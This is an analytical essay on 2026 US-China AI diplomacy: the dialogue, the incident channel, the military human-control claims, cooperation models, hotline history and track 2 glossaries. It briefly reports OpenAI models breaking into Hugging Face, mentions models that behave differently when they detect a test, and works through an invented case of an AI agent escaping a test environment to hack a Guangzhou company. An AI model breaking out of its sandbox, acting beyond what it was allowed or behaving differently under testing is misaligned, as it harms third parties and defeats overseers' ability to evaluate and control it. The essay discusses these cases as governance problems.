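Between May and September, China gained the word "respect" in the White House's description of the relationship. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Beijing said the presidents wanted a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". In September the White House wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same wording as the Chinese government. The addition required no concession from Washington, but Beijing cares about equal standing, and "respect" is one of the words its diplomats use for it. Bessent went back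 to "balance and reciprocity" in a speech on 10 November, according to the Straits Times article *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### New York: AI joins the trade talks

On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead on trade with the United States, met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) is almost entirely about trade. It mentions AI only in the last sentence, where it reports that the two sides "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

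The American account had much more about AI. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip controls were not part of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

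Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry gave the New York meeting more weight, calling it the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In the Chinese wording carried by CCTV News, He and Bessent held the dialogue as their countries' lead persons.

The New York talks were the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, but their diplomats had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) omits that qualification and calls New York the first AI dialogue.

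When the two governments announced the dialogue in Washington a few days later, both promised a "next" exchange, although they were only just setting the dialogue up. The ministry's way of counting would also explain that wording, because it makes New York the first exchange.

### What changes when economic officials lead

The head of a foreign ministry department led the Chinese team in Geneva, and two mid-level officials led the Americans. A vice premier and a Treasury secretary have far more authority and can take a disagreement directly to their presidents. Bessent made his proposal on 20 September, and both governments had announced a channel by 26 September. The approaching summit probably helped too, because officials wanted something for the presidents to announce.

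Economic officials also meet regularly. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade talks, and the commerce ministry promised to continue follow-up work through the same mechanism. The Geneva talks had no regular schedule, and nobody had to explain why there was no second round.

The disadvantage is that the same officials must divide their time between AI, tariffs, farm goods and export controls. He, Bessent and Greer spoke again by video on 6 November, the month the next AI exchange was due. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI, but reports that the Chinese side "expressed serious concern" about recent American restrictions. The account is only a few sentences long, so the officials may have discussed AI anyway, but it shows what Beijing wanted the public to know about the call.

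Neither He nor Bessent runs the agencies that know most about dangerous models. Bessent expects the two countries to compare testing methods, but the main American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and he was publicly quarrelling with its head in November. In China, the Cyberspace Administration supervises the companies and their models. The September sentences on AI name no agency on either side. Without the testers, He and Bessent could hardly agree on what counts as a failed test, even if they agreed that testing is important.

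It is also unclear whether China has put all its AI diplomacy under the trade talks. In late September, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to keep up exchanges through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials had used nearly the same name for the Geneva talks, which the foreign ministry led. Beijing may have one dialogue that two ministries describe differently, or it may want a diplomatic track as well as an economic one. American negotiators would need to know which, because diplomats are more likely to raise the UN, and trade officials to raise chips.

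### Washington: one dialogue, two names

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and spent about 90 minutes with Trump in the Oval Office on the 24th. Hours before that meeting, Trump posted that SI would be "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also."

China's foreign ministry published its readout first. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Xi also wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI and to keep it under human control.

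The ministry also quoted Trump as saying that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and reported that he said the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on it. The White House had still not published its own readout the next morning, so for most of a day the public knew Trump's views only from his post before the meeting and what Chinese diplomats reported afterward.

Trump's post and the Chinese readout are compatible, because a president can oppose new rules and still want to talk. But Chinese officials chose which of his remarks to publish and may have adjusted the wording. Their English version has Trump saying "AI", although he had told the UN about his new name for it two days earlier.

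Trump was partly right about China's position. In the published quotations, Xi did not ask for limits on how fast anyone develops AI, and China's foreign ministry had criticised Amodei's call for a slowdown that same month. But Xi wanted international rules, which Trump had just rejected at the UN. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, which is accurate about tone but makes Xi sound more willing to restrict AI development than he was in the published quotations.

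The White House issued its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September. The next day Xinhua published a short bulletin on only the AI agreement, *Urgent* (2026), followed a few hours later by the full Chinese list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the same text from the State Council's website. The American wording in this table comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

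| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both presidents agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

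The two governments' sentences are so alike that officials must have negotiated them. Each government then put its own country first and used its own word for the technology.

The White House claim that Xi adopted the new term has little support on the Chinese side. The list of outcomes does not use it, and Chinese officials kept writing "AI" in English through October and November. Xi may have told Trump that he did not mind the phrase, which the White House could then present as an agreement. Or he may have agreed to adopt it, and his own officials chose not to carry that out.

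Someone who took the term in its research sense might think that an "SI incident" excludes an accident with an ordinary chatbot or coding agent, which neither government seems to intend. The officials who write the channel's rules could avoid this confusion by defining an incident by what happened, such as a break-in at a hospital, rather than by the technology's name.

The word "benefits" is useful to Beijing because Chinese officials can take it to cover access to technology, while American officials can use it to talk about growth. On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi went well beyond the agreed sentence and said that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". Kratsios had warned against that kind of drift a few weeks earlier.

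According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang said this to two private Americans, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who were in China for a forum on global governance. His remark is good evidence of what Beijing would like the dialogue to become, but because he wasn't negotiating, it is weak evidence of what China's negotiators have asked for.

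The Chinese list also omits chip controls. If Beijing had won even a promise to discuss them, it would have had good reason to include it. AI came seventh of the eight items, between drug enforcement and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. That order probably means little, since Xinhua issued a separate urgent bulletin on the AI agreement.

### What the incident channel covers

The two governments have agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, but they have not published any duty to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would count and what kind of notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes (2026) found in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements still did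 not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

American officials have described the threshold for incident alerts in different ways. In New York, Bessent proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. By November he was talking about prompt warnings of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The September sentences include no threshold.

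OpenAI's accident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face, shows why the wording matters. Under the New York wording, Washington could have decided that the break-in did not threaten national security and sent no warning. Under the November wording, it would probably have sent one, because a leading American model had attacked a real company.

Open-weight models raise a harder problem. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it against an American hospital, Beijing might know nothing about it, and the developer could not see what others do with their copies. Washington would want to ask Beijing about the incident rather than wait for a warning. The agreed phrase, "communication channel", is broad enough to allow questions, while Bessent's talk of alerts suggests something narrower.

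Bessent and He can set up a channel, but they cannot staff it themselves around the clock. Whoever receives an alert needs enough technical knowledge to understand it and enough authority to contact a minister at any hour. Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which leaders used to discuss weapons that their own governments controlled. An AI accident, however, is likely to begin inside a private company, so a government can warn its rival only after the company has noticed the problem and reported it.

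A useful warning might include the weakness that the model exploited, which the other government could then exploit too. A vague warning would be safer to send but might not help anyone stop the attack. The two governments would have to settle how much detail to give, whether the receiver may warn companies or other countries, and whether it may use the information in an export-control case. They would also need a way to declare an incident over.

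The Chinese list also says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but it does not connect this to the AI channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported continuing military talks alongside the AI agreement. If an AI-controlled naval drone strayed towards the other side's ship, the officers involved would presumably use the military line.

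On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times, and gave no sign that anyone had used or tested it. Missing details are normal a few months after an announcement, and the governments may have settled some of them in private.

### Shenzhen: human control of what

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, AsiaOne reports.

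That would go well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the commitment in two ways, first referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would be too slow, makes a military decision. It might break the first version of the rule but not the second, since nobody has launched a major operation. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because a commander who approves the launch of a hundred drones has been involved even if the drones then choose their own targets.

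The Chinese account contains no such commitment. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own appeal, not as an agreement between the presidents. It distinguishes between the two, since it does report one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

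Xi's sentence applies to all AI, so it covers more technology than Bessent's, but it requires less because it does not specify which decisions people must make. A government could accept it and still build weapons that select targets, on the grounds that officers wrote the orders and can switch the weapons off.

The mismatch may have arisen because Xi agreed to the military point in the room and then had his officials leave it out. The first Chinese readout after the Lima meeting also omitted a point about military AI, which a fuller version included a few hours later. Alternatively, Xi may have repeated his general line about human control, and Bessent may have applied it to the armed forces. Bessent had a reason to make the trip sound productive, and his department has no responsibility for weapons.

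In Lima, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons in matching words. The Shenzhen commitment rests on one official's account, which differs from one sentence to the next. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Without Chinese confirmation, the commitment is best treated as an American report of an oral understanding.

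Bessent also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. That is optimistic, because a weapon that does not wait for human approval can react faster, so each military has a reason to drop the approval step if it suspects that the other has done so. Inspectors could count missiles but would find it much harder to tell from outside whether a human approved a particular strike.

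The claim that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" has even less support. It appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which puts the phrase in quotation marks but names no speaker where it first uses it. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks contain the phrase.

Another reason to be careful with the BigGo Finance report is that it says the two sides agreed to maintain the trade truce that expires in January, while a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne two days later treats the truce's fate as a matter for December. "Minimum guardrails" could loosely describe the military understanding, or the dialogue and channel from September, so the phrase is not good evidence of a separate agreement.

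BigGo Finance also reports Trump saying that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into a definition. If that is right, the presidents were still using the term loosely two months after the White House announced they had adopted it.

The two leaders' public messages had not changed much either. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described Shenzhen in nearly the same terms that The Business Times had used for Washington. The leaders seemed warm toward each other, and Ng reports that they held hands and hugged briefly, but also that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved.

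### Did the November exchange take place?

Whether both governments kept their promise depends on what counts as an exchange. In a September report carried by The Korea Times, the South Korean news agency Yonhap said the phrase probably referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, so on that reading both governments kept their promise.

Bessent had led people to expect something more technical. He had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he wanted the dialogue to include an exchange on testing. That exchange would need specialists from both countries, not just their presidents.

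On 17 November EconoTimes still listed the November talks as due. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions a separate session of the dialogue, a list of participants or an exchange on testing. Officials may have held a session quietly, in Shenzhen or in the last days of the month. The public record confirms that the presidents talked about AI, but not whether the dialogue they set up in September has met.

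This is a small but useful test of the arrangement, because the two governments set themselves a deadline that was easy to meet and report. If they held a working session and kept it private, they may have wanted to speak more candidly than they could with a published readout. If they counted the presidents' conversation as the session instead, the dialogue was not yet operating separately from the presidents' own talks.

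Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to deal with the tariff cuts and the truce there, but mentions no plan for AI. In September the Chinese government said only that each president intended to attend the other's summit. AI could still come up in the action plan that they agreed to draw up in Shenzhen, or when Trump presents the Carolina Principles to the other leaders.

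Bessent said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view". A modest result there could still be valuable. The two governments could publish a date for the next session, name the offices that will answer the incident channel, or issue matching sentences on military decisions. Any of these would settle something their 2026 statements have left open.

The table sets out what each government has said it expects from the talks and what it has announced.

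| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Shared risks, testing before release and human judgment in command; chip controls stay out | Risks and benefits, joint prevention of misuse and human control; Wang adds rules for the whole world |
| Forum | A two-country dialogue that must not lead to global governance; Bessent is its main public voice | An "inter-governmental" dialogue, which the commerce ministry places under the trade talks led by He |
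| Outcome sought | Warnings of serious incidents and an exchange of good practice | Continued dialogue and closer coordination on safety; Wang hopes for standards that other countries can use |
| Outcome announced | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", incident channel and a shared term; Bessent adds human involvement in major military operations | "AI Dialogue" and incident channel; Xi's general call for human control, with no military commitment in Xinhua's account |

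## Whether different views explain what the talks achieve

The talks between the United States and China on AI may have produced so little because the two countries want different things from them. Rivalry could also explain it, since rivals who agreed completely about AI might still refuse to help each other. Even governments that agreed and wanted to help might have no way to check each other's promises, or no official authorized to answer the other side's calls.

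### Three explanations for thin results

If different views are the main obstacle, the talks are likely to progress on the dangers both governments take seriously and stall on the rest. The dispute over the agenda in Geneva fits that pattern. So does the restart of talks in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears of hacking in both governments. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control is the wrong model for AI partly because perceptions of risk differ.

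The timing of the earlier talks does not fit the idea that different views explain what the talks achieve. Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap on seven of eight kinds of AI risk in documents they collected a month before the Geneva talks. After Geneva, the governments held no official AI talks for more than two years.

If rivalry rather than different views explained what the talks achieve, each government would refuse even a measure it thought useful if the measure helped the other side catch up or pull ahead. Both countries fear criminals with AI models that are good at hacking, yet Washington keeps its detailed test results to itself and Beijing has not promised to hold back open-weight models. But rivalry does not stop every agreement. The two governments agreed on the incident channel in the same month that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying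 models.

The third explanation is that the governments lack trust, working channels and ways to verify promises. If so, they would sign measures that need no checking, avoid those that do, and often fail to use what they signed. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University names verification and "persistent deficits in strategic trust" as obstacles. Sun also notes that after Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides promised to continue cooperating on AI. No official dialogue followed until the New York meeting in September 2026.

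Some evidence fits more than one explanation. On 8 September 2026 Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, points out that Chinese cooperation might therefore change his answer. If so, the obstacle to a pause is a lack of trust. But Bessent may also want to keep the American lead whatever China does, in which case citing China would be a convenient way to justify not pausing.

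Rivalry can also shape what governments say they fear. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, uncertainty about AI turns risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship", in which each government stresses the dangers that suit its position. This is partly right, but American views have changed while America's position has not. The United States led in AI under both Biden and Trump, but only Trump called the existential threat a hoax. Views therefore have some influence apart from rivalry.

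### When a government would accept a joint measure

A simple model shows how much disagreement a joint measure can survive. Suppose a government accepts the measure whenever

p × L > c

Here p is how much the government thinks the measure lowers the probability of a disaster, L is the loss the disaster would cause, and c is the measure's cost to the government itself.

The table applies this rule to an alert line and to a joint slowdown in AI development. All the numbers are invented. The sceptical government puts each probability at a tenth of the worried government's figure.

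| Invented figures | Alert line | Joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the disaster (L) | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Cost to each government (c) | $20 million | $200 billion |
| Worried government: probability averted (p) | 1% | 5% |
| Worried government: expected benefit (p × L) | $1 billion: accepts | $500 billion: accepts |
| Sceptical government: probability averted (p) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
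| Sceptical government: expected benefit (p × L) | $100 million: accepts | $50 billion: refuses |

The worried government expects the alert line to be worth fifty times its cost, so both governments could support it even if their probability estimates differed by a factor of up to fifty. It expects the slowdown to be worth only two and a half times its cost, so they could both support that only if their estimates differed by no more than a factor of two and a half.

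Either country could be the one sceptical about the risk of losing control of AI, since neither Trump nor the Chinese think tank that Concordia AI described treats it as a pressing danger.

The simple rule omits verification and relative advantage. Let q be the chance that the other side keeps its promise, and r the value of any ground lost to the rival. A government now accepts if

q × p × L > c + r

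Suppose both governments take the worried view of the slowdown and expect a benefit of $500 billion. If each sees only a 30 per cent chance that the other will comply, the expected benefit falls to $150 billion, less than the $200 billion cost, and both refuse. Now suppose inspectors could guarantee compliance, but the leading country values its lost lead at $400 billion. The slowdown would then cost that country $600 billion in all, more than the $500 billion benefit, so it would still refuse.

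Different views change p and L, rivalry raises r, and poor verification lowers q. Any of the three can prevent a slowdown, so the absence of a slowdown does not show which is responsible. They can also reinforce each other, since a country that slows down while its rival cheats loses more ground.

Even the alert line needs some trust. If the sceptical government thought its rival would use the line honestly only one time in ten, the expected benefit would drop to $10 million, half the line's cost.

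The model also treats each government as a single person, but the official who has to admit an accident bears the embarrassment, while everyone benefits from the admission. Governments also sign agreements for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as giving two presidents a result to announce.

### Rules at sea and unanswered calls

The United States and the Soviet Union showed in 1972 that rivals can agree on safety rules without sharing aims. Their ships had been colliding and their aircraft flying dangerously close to each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington proposed talks in March 1968, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972. They agreed to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance.

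Zhang's *Beyond Competition* uses American records of the IncSea negotiations to argue that each government cared most about reducing incidents in a way that suited its other military aims. Zhang concludes that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" without easing the tension between them. The agreement lasted nonetheless. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary IncSea celebrations* (2022) describes American and Russian delegations celebrating the fortieth anniversary together in 2012, but reports no celebration of the fiftieth, when Russia was at war in Ukraine.

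This is good evidence that countries with different goals can still make useful agreements. But the sea rules had two advantages that AI agreements lack. A captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance, and each government commanded its own ships.

China and the United States made a maritime agreement in 1998. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it borrowed many provisions from the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, including confidential yearly consultations hosted in turn, but left out a signalling system that the Americans and Soviets had created. A Chinese expert quoted in South China Morning Post's *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?* wrote that military talks had since been stuck on "safety versus security". American officers wanted safer encounters near China's coast, while Beijing objected to the American operations that led to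 them.

The two countries also set up a presidential phone link in 1998, a defence line in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. Few of their urgent calls and messages got a quick answer. Most of the cases below come from Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), and the 2009 case comes from Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
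|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The US accidentally bombs China's embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American and a Chinese military aircraft collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | The phone rings unanswered; officials talk about 24 hours later |
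| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | The ship acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | China fears a US attack before the American election | General Mark Milley reaches and reassures his Chinese counterpart |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses Austin's call |

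The equipment on the defence line worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the line for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When a call concerned anything sensitive, however, they promised to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen". The 2008 agreement also allows at least 48 hours for a reply, a long time if software is spreading through a network.

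Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines encourage American risk-taking, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists see a crisis partly as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. Junior officials who talk to a foreign government without permission risk being accused of foreign influence, so nobody speaks until the leadership settles on a position.

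All three explanations apply here. The two governments have different ideas of what a hotline is for, Beijing seeks advantage in a crisis, and the Chinese system gives the person answering the phone no authority to speak. Freeman and McFarland also find that China values negotiating such lines as a way to repair relations. China's agreement to the AI incident channel is therefore weak evidence that anyone will answer it.

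These accounts come from American officials and scholars, and most of the crises began over American forces near China or over Taiwan. An AI accident might be less politically sensitive. The 2020 call is the most encouraging precedent, because Beijing feared an imminent attack and wanted to know what Washington intended. If that precedent holds, Chinese officials would readily accept an American warning about an American model but would be slower to answer American questions about a Chinese one.

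### What unofficial talks have produced

Track 2 talks have made more progress on vocabulary than on policy. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Early on, the participants found that they needed definitions to understand each other's views precisely, according to Brookings (2025). They decided to write parallel glossaries, one by each team.

The American team published its first terms in August 2024, then added nine in March 2025 and one in January 2026 (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024)). At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 risk-related terms and each defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025)).

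The entries on "loss of control" show why the work is useful, because the American and Chinese definitions differ. The American experts use the term when people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese entry in the second Tsinghua CISS glossary, by the military law scholar Li Qiang, also covers a system that fails to pursue the goals people intended, even if someone can still switch it off. It also includes terrorists obtaining weapons knowledge from a model, which American officials would call misuse.

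The American glossary defines an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. This is broader than the definition used by many researchers, who reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the purpose was to understand "why we define things differently" as well as to agree on definitions.

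Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* says the dialogue also produced agreement on human control over nuclear decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* says track 2 helped prepare for the Geneva talks. These claims are plausible but hard to check, because governments rarely say where they got an idea and the organisers have reason to emphasise their own influence.

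The clearest practical result came from a different set of contacts. Freeman and McFarland report that private channels carried Chinese fears of an American attack to the Pentagon in 2020, which helps explain why Milley's call succeeded. Both worked at the US Institute of Peace, which supported such contacts until it closed, so they have a stake in the argument. But the case does show private experts providing an early account of the other side's fears, which the official channel lacked.

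Unofficial groups have since turned to the risk of losing control of AI. Kelly and Beall write in *Ahead of Beijing* that they visited Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit and argued there that common cause on shared AI risks "is not a concession". They describe their own argument more fully than their hosts' replies.

### An agent in the wrong network

An invented case shows how the incident channel might work. An American company is testing an AI agent's hacking ability in what its engineers believe is a closed copy of the internet. But someone has left a real connection open, and on Monday night the agent breaks into the payment system of a logistics company in Guangzhou.

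The Guangzhou company detects an intruder operating from American servers within hours. The American developer notices strange entries in its logs on Tuesday morning, stops the agent and calls its lawyers. Officials in Washington know nothing until the developer tells them. Chinese officials are used to companies that answer closely to a regulator, so they may assume the White House knew at once and take each hour of silence as deliberate.

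By Tuesday afternoon Washington has to decide whether to send a warning. Some American officials would want to wait until they understood what had happened, and others would doubt that a break-in at a logistics company was serious enough. Beijing would expect to hear immediately. In 2023 Beijing itself made the mistake of sharing information about its balloon slowly, apparently because it thought the matter minor, according to RSIS (2023). A government tends to judge an accident by its own intentions, which the other side cannot see.

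On Tuesday evening, Washington sends a message giving the time of the break-in and the addresses of the servers, and saying that the agent has stopped. The message leaves out the software flaw the agent used, because American systems have the same flaw. Chinese engineers need that detail to find anything the agent left behind, so they suspect that Washington is hiding something.

Different definitions of losing control also cause trouble. An American official might write that nobody had lost control of the agent, because the developer could stop it. By Li's definition, the developer had lost control, because the agent was doing something its makers never intended. A Chinese reader could therefore take the official's accurate statement for a lie.

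Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the message, because a spy whose operation had failed could send the same one. Xiao Qian warns that governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous (Xiao and colleagues). If the agent entered a nuclear command network instead, leaders might have only minutes to decide, according to The Straits Times.

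Chinese lawyers would also ask whether the American government was responsible. Tsinghua CISS suggests borrowing two standards from the law on armed groups. Under the stricter one, "effective control", a state must have given direct orders for the act. Under the looser one, "overall control", the state need only fund, train or equip the group and help plan its operations. If the Pentagon had paid for and helped design the hacking test, the American government could be responsible under the looser standard but not the stricter one.

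The timing of a warning would help most in interpreting it. A warning that arrived before the Guangzhou company noticed anything would be more convincing, since a spy would gain little by sending it. Details that matched the victim's own logs would also make it more convincing.

In the follow-up, Washington would want Beijing to confirm that the system was clean and close the case. Beijing would probably want an explanation and some action against the developer. The Center for American Progress reports that a China Central Television post in September 2026 demanded that the United States investigate its AI companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to disclose risks. American officials might dismiss such a demand as propaganda, and Chinese officials might take that refusal as proof that Washington protects its companies. If Chinese investigators broke into the American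 servers to trace the agent, the developer could report a second attack, this time from China.

If a Chinese AI agent entered an American hospital's network, Washington would probably call first. Judging by past behaviour, Beijing would need time to answer. A former American defence official told VOA that Chinese officials have to "align their messaging" before they will schedule a conversation. The hospital could not wait that long, and Americans would be tempted to see the delay as a sign of guilt.

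### Designing talks around the disagreement

Most proposals for the dialogue begin with a narrow agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practice on cyberattacks, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Each government would give up little under this agenda, but it would leave out much of what Beijing wants to discuss, so Chinese officials could reasonably see it as American rather than neutral.

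A Chinese framework from Tsinghua CISS could help narrow the talks. It sorts risks into misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. The first two match American concerns fairly well, so negotiators could start with those. They could leave systemic risks for later, because that category is broad enough to include almost any complaint about the AI economy.

Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed an even smaller first step at an October event reported by China Daily. Under his "selective sharing", the two sides would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan suggested comparing ways to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Sheehan's idea is more useful technically but would reveal more about each country's methods, so Chan's is the better first step.

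GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* defends starting small by pointing to civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where countries began with practical risk reduction and built larger systems later. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a report on how an AI agent broke into a network might help a rival do the same, whereas a crash report seldom helps a rival build a better air force.

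A second group of proposals would protect technical work from political quarrels. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes. Godek and Elmgren suggest in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* a coordinating group with separate subgroups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Participants would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the 1998 maritime agreement because its meetings were regular and narrow in scope.

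That precedent supports the routine meetings more than the emergency warnings. China has often suspended contacts during a crisis and resumed them later, so a review two months after an accident may be more dependable than a call on the night it happens. Regular meetings would also let engineers explain in advance what an accidental intrusion looks like.

Separating the tracks completely would be a mistake. Chan says that Chinese participation needs a "green light from the top", and the hotlines failed largely because the people answering them had no authority. The leaders could instead approve in advance a short list of actions for technical staff, such as confirming receipt, exchanging server addresses and saying whether an agent is still running. Freeman and McFarland discuss a text-only line on which the recipient could acknowledge a message without a formal reply. In the Guangzhou case,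 Washington would then know within minutes that someone had read its warning.

Agreed definitions would remove some misunderstandings, but the glossaries show that they take a long time to produce. Until they exist, the channel could use a list of events that trigger a warning, starting with an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a real company's network.

It would be harder to agree on the broader distinction that the Chinese television post draws between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress considers this distinction the right starting point and wants a narrow definition that could be expanded later. But Beijing could use it to argue that chip controls are only competition, and Washington to argue that Chinese open-weight models are a threat. Defining events instead would postpone that argument.

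None of these designs would produce a joint slowdown. They make small measures easier to adopt and raise the chance that each side will use them, but they don't change the value of a lead in AI.

### Cover and information for a rival

Critics in both countries suspect the other side of using talks as cover. American critics fear that Beijing will talk about safety while it catches up. The Chinese suspicion is older and comes from the military hotlines. According to Fortune, Chinese leaders see the hotlines as a way for Americans to avoid the consequences of a provocation by talking. A Chinese official with that suspicion would see the message about Guangzhou as another example.

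The fear of giving away information also has some basis. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, the former export control officer who supports the talks, on learning "how to exploit" Chinese vulnerabilities.

The Center for American Progress argues that both countries should publish their research on keeping AI under control. It says the United States might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use those methods in models that people download worldwide. This argument is persuasive for methods that make a model safer, but less so for tests that show exactly how to get past its safeguards.

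Better rules are less likely to resolve the suspicion that the talks are cover, because a government can attend every meeting and still stay silent in an emergency. Drills would not settle it either, since Chinese staff answered the Pentagon's test calls and that did not show how they would respond in an emergency. A better test would use a real accident that is already public. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and take questions. Washington would reveal little, and could then ask Beijing for a similar account of a Chinese accident.
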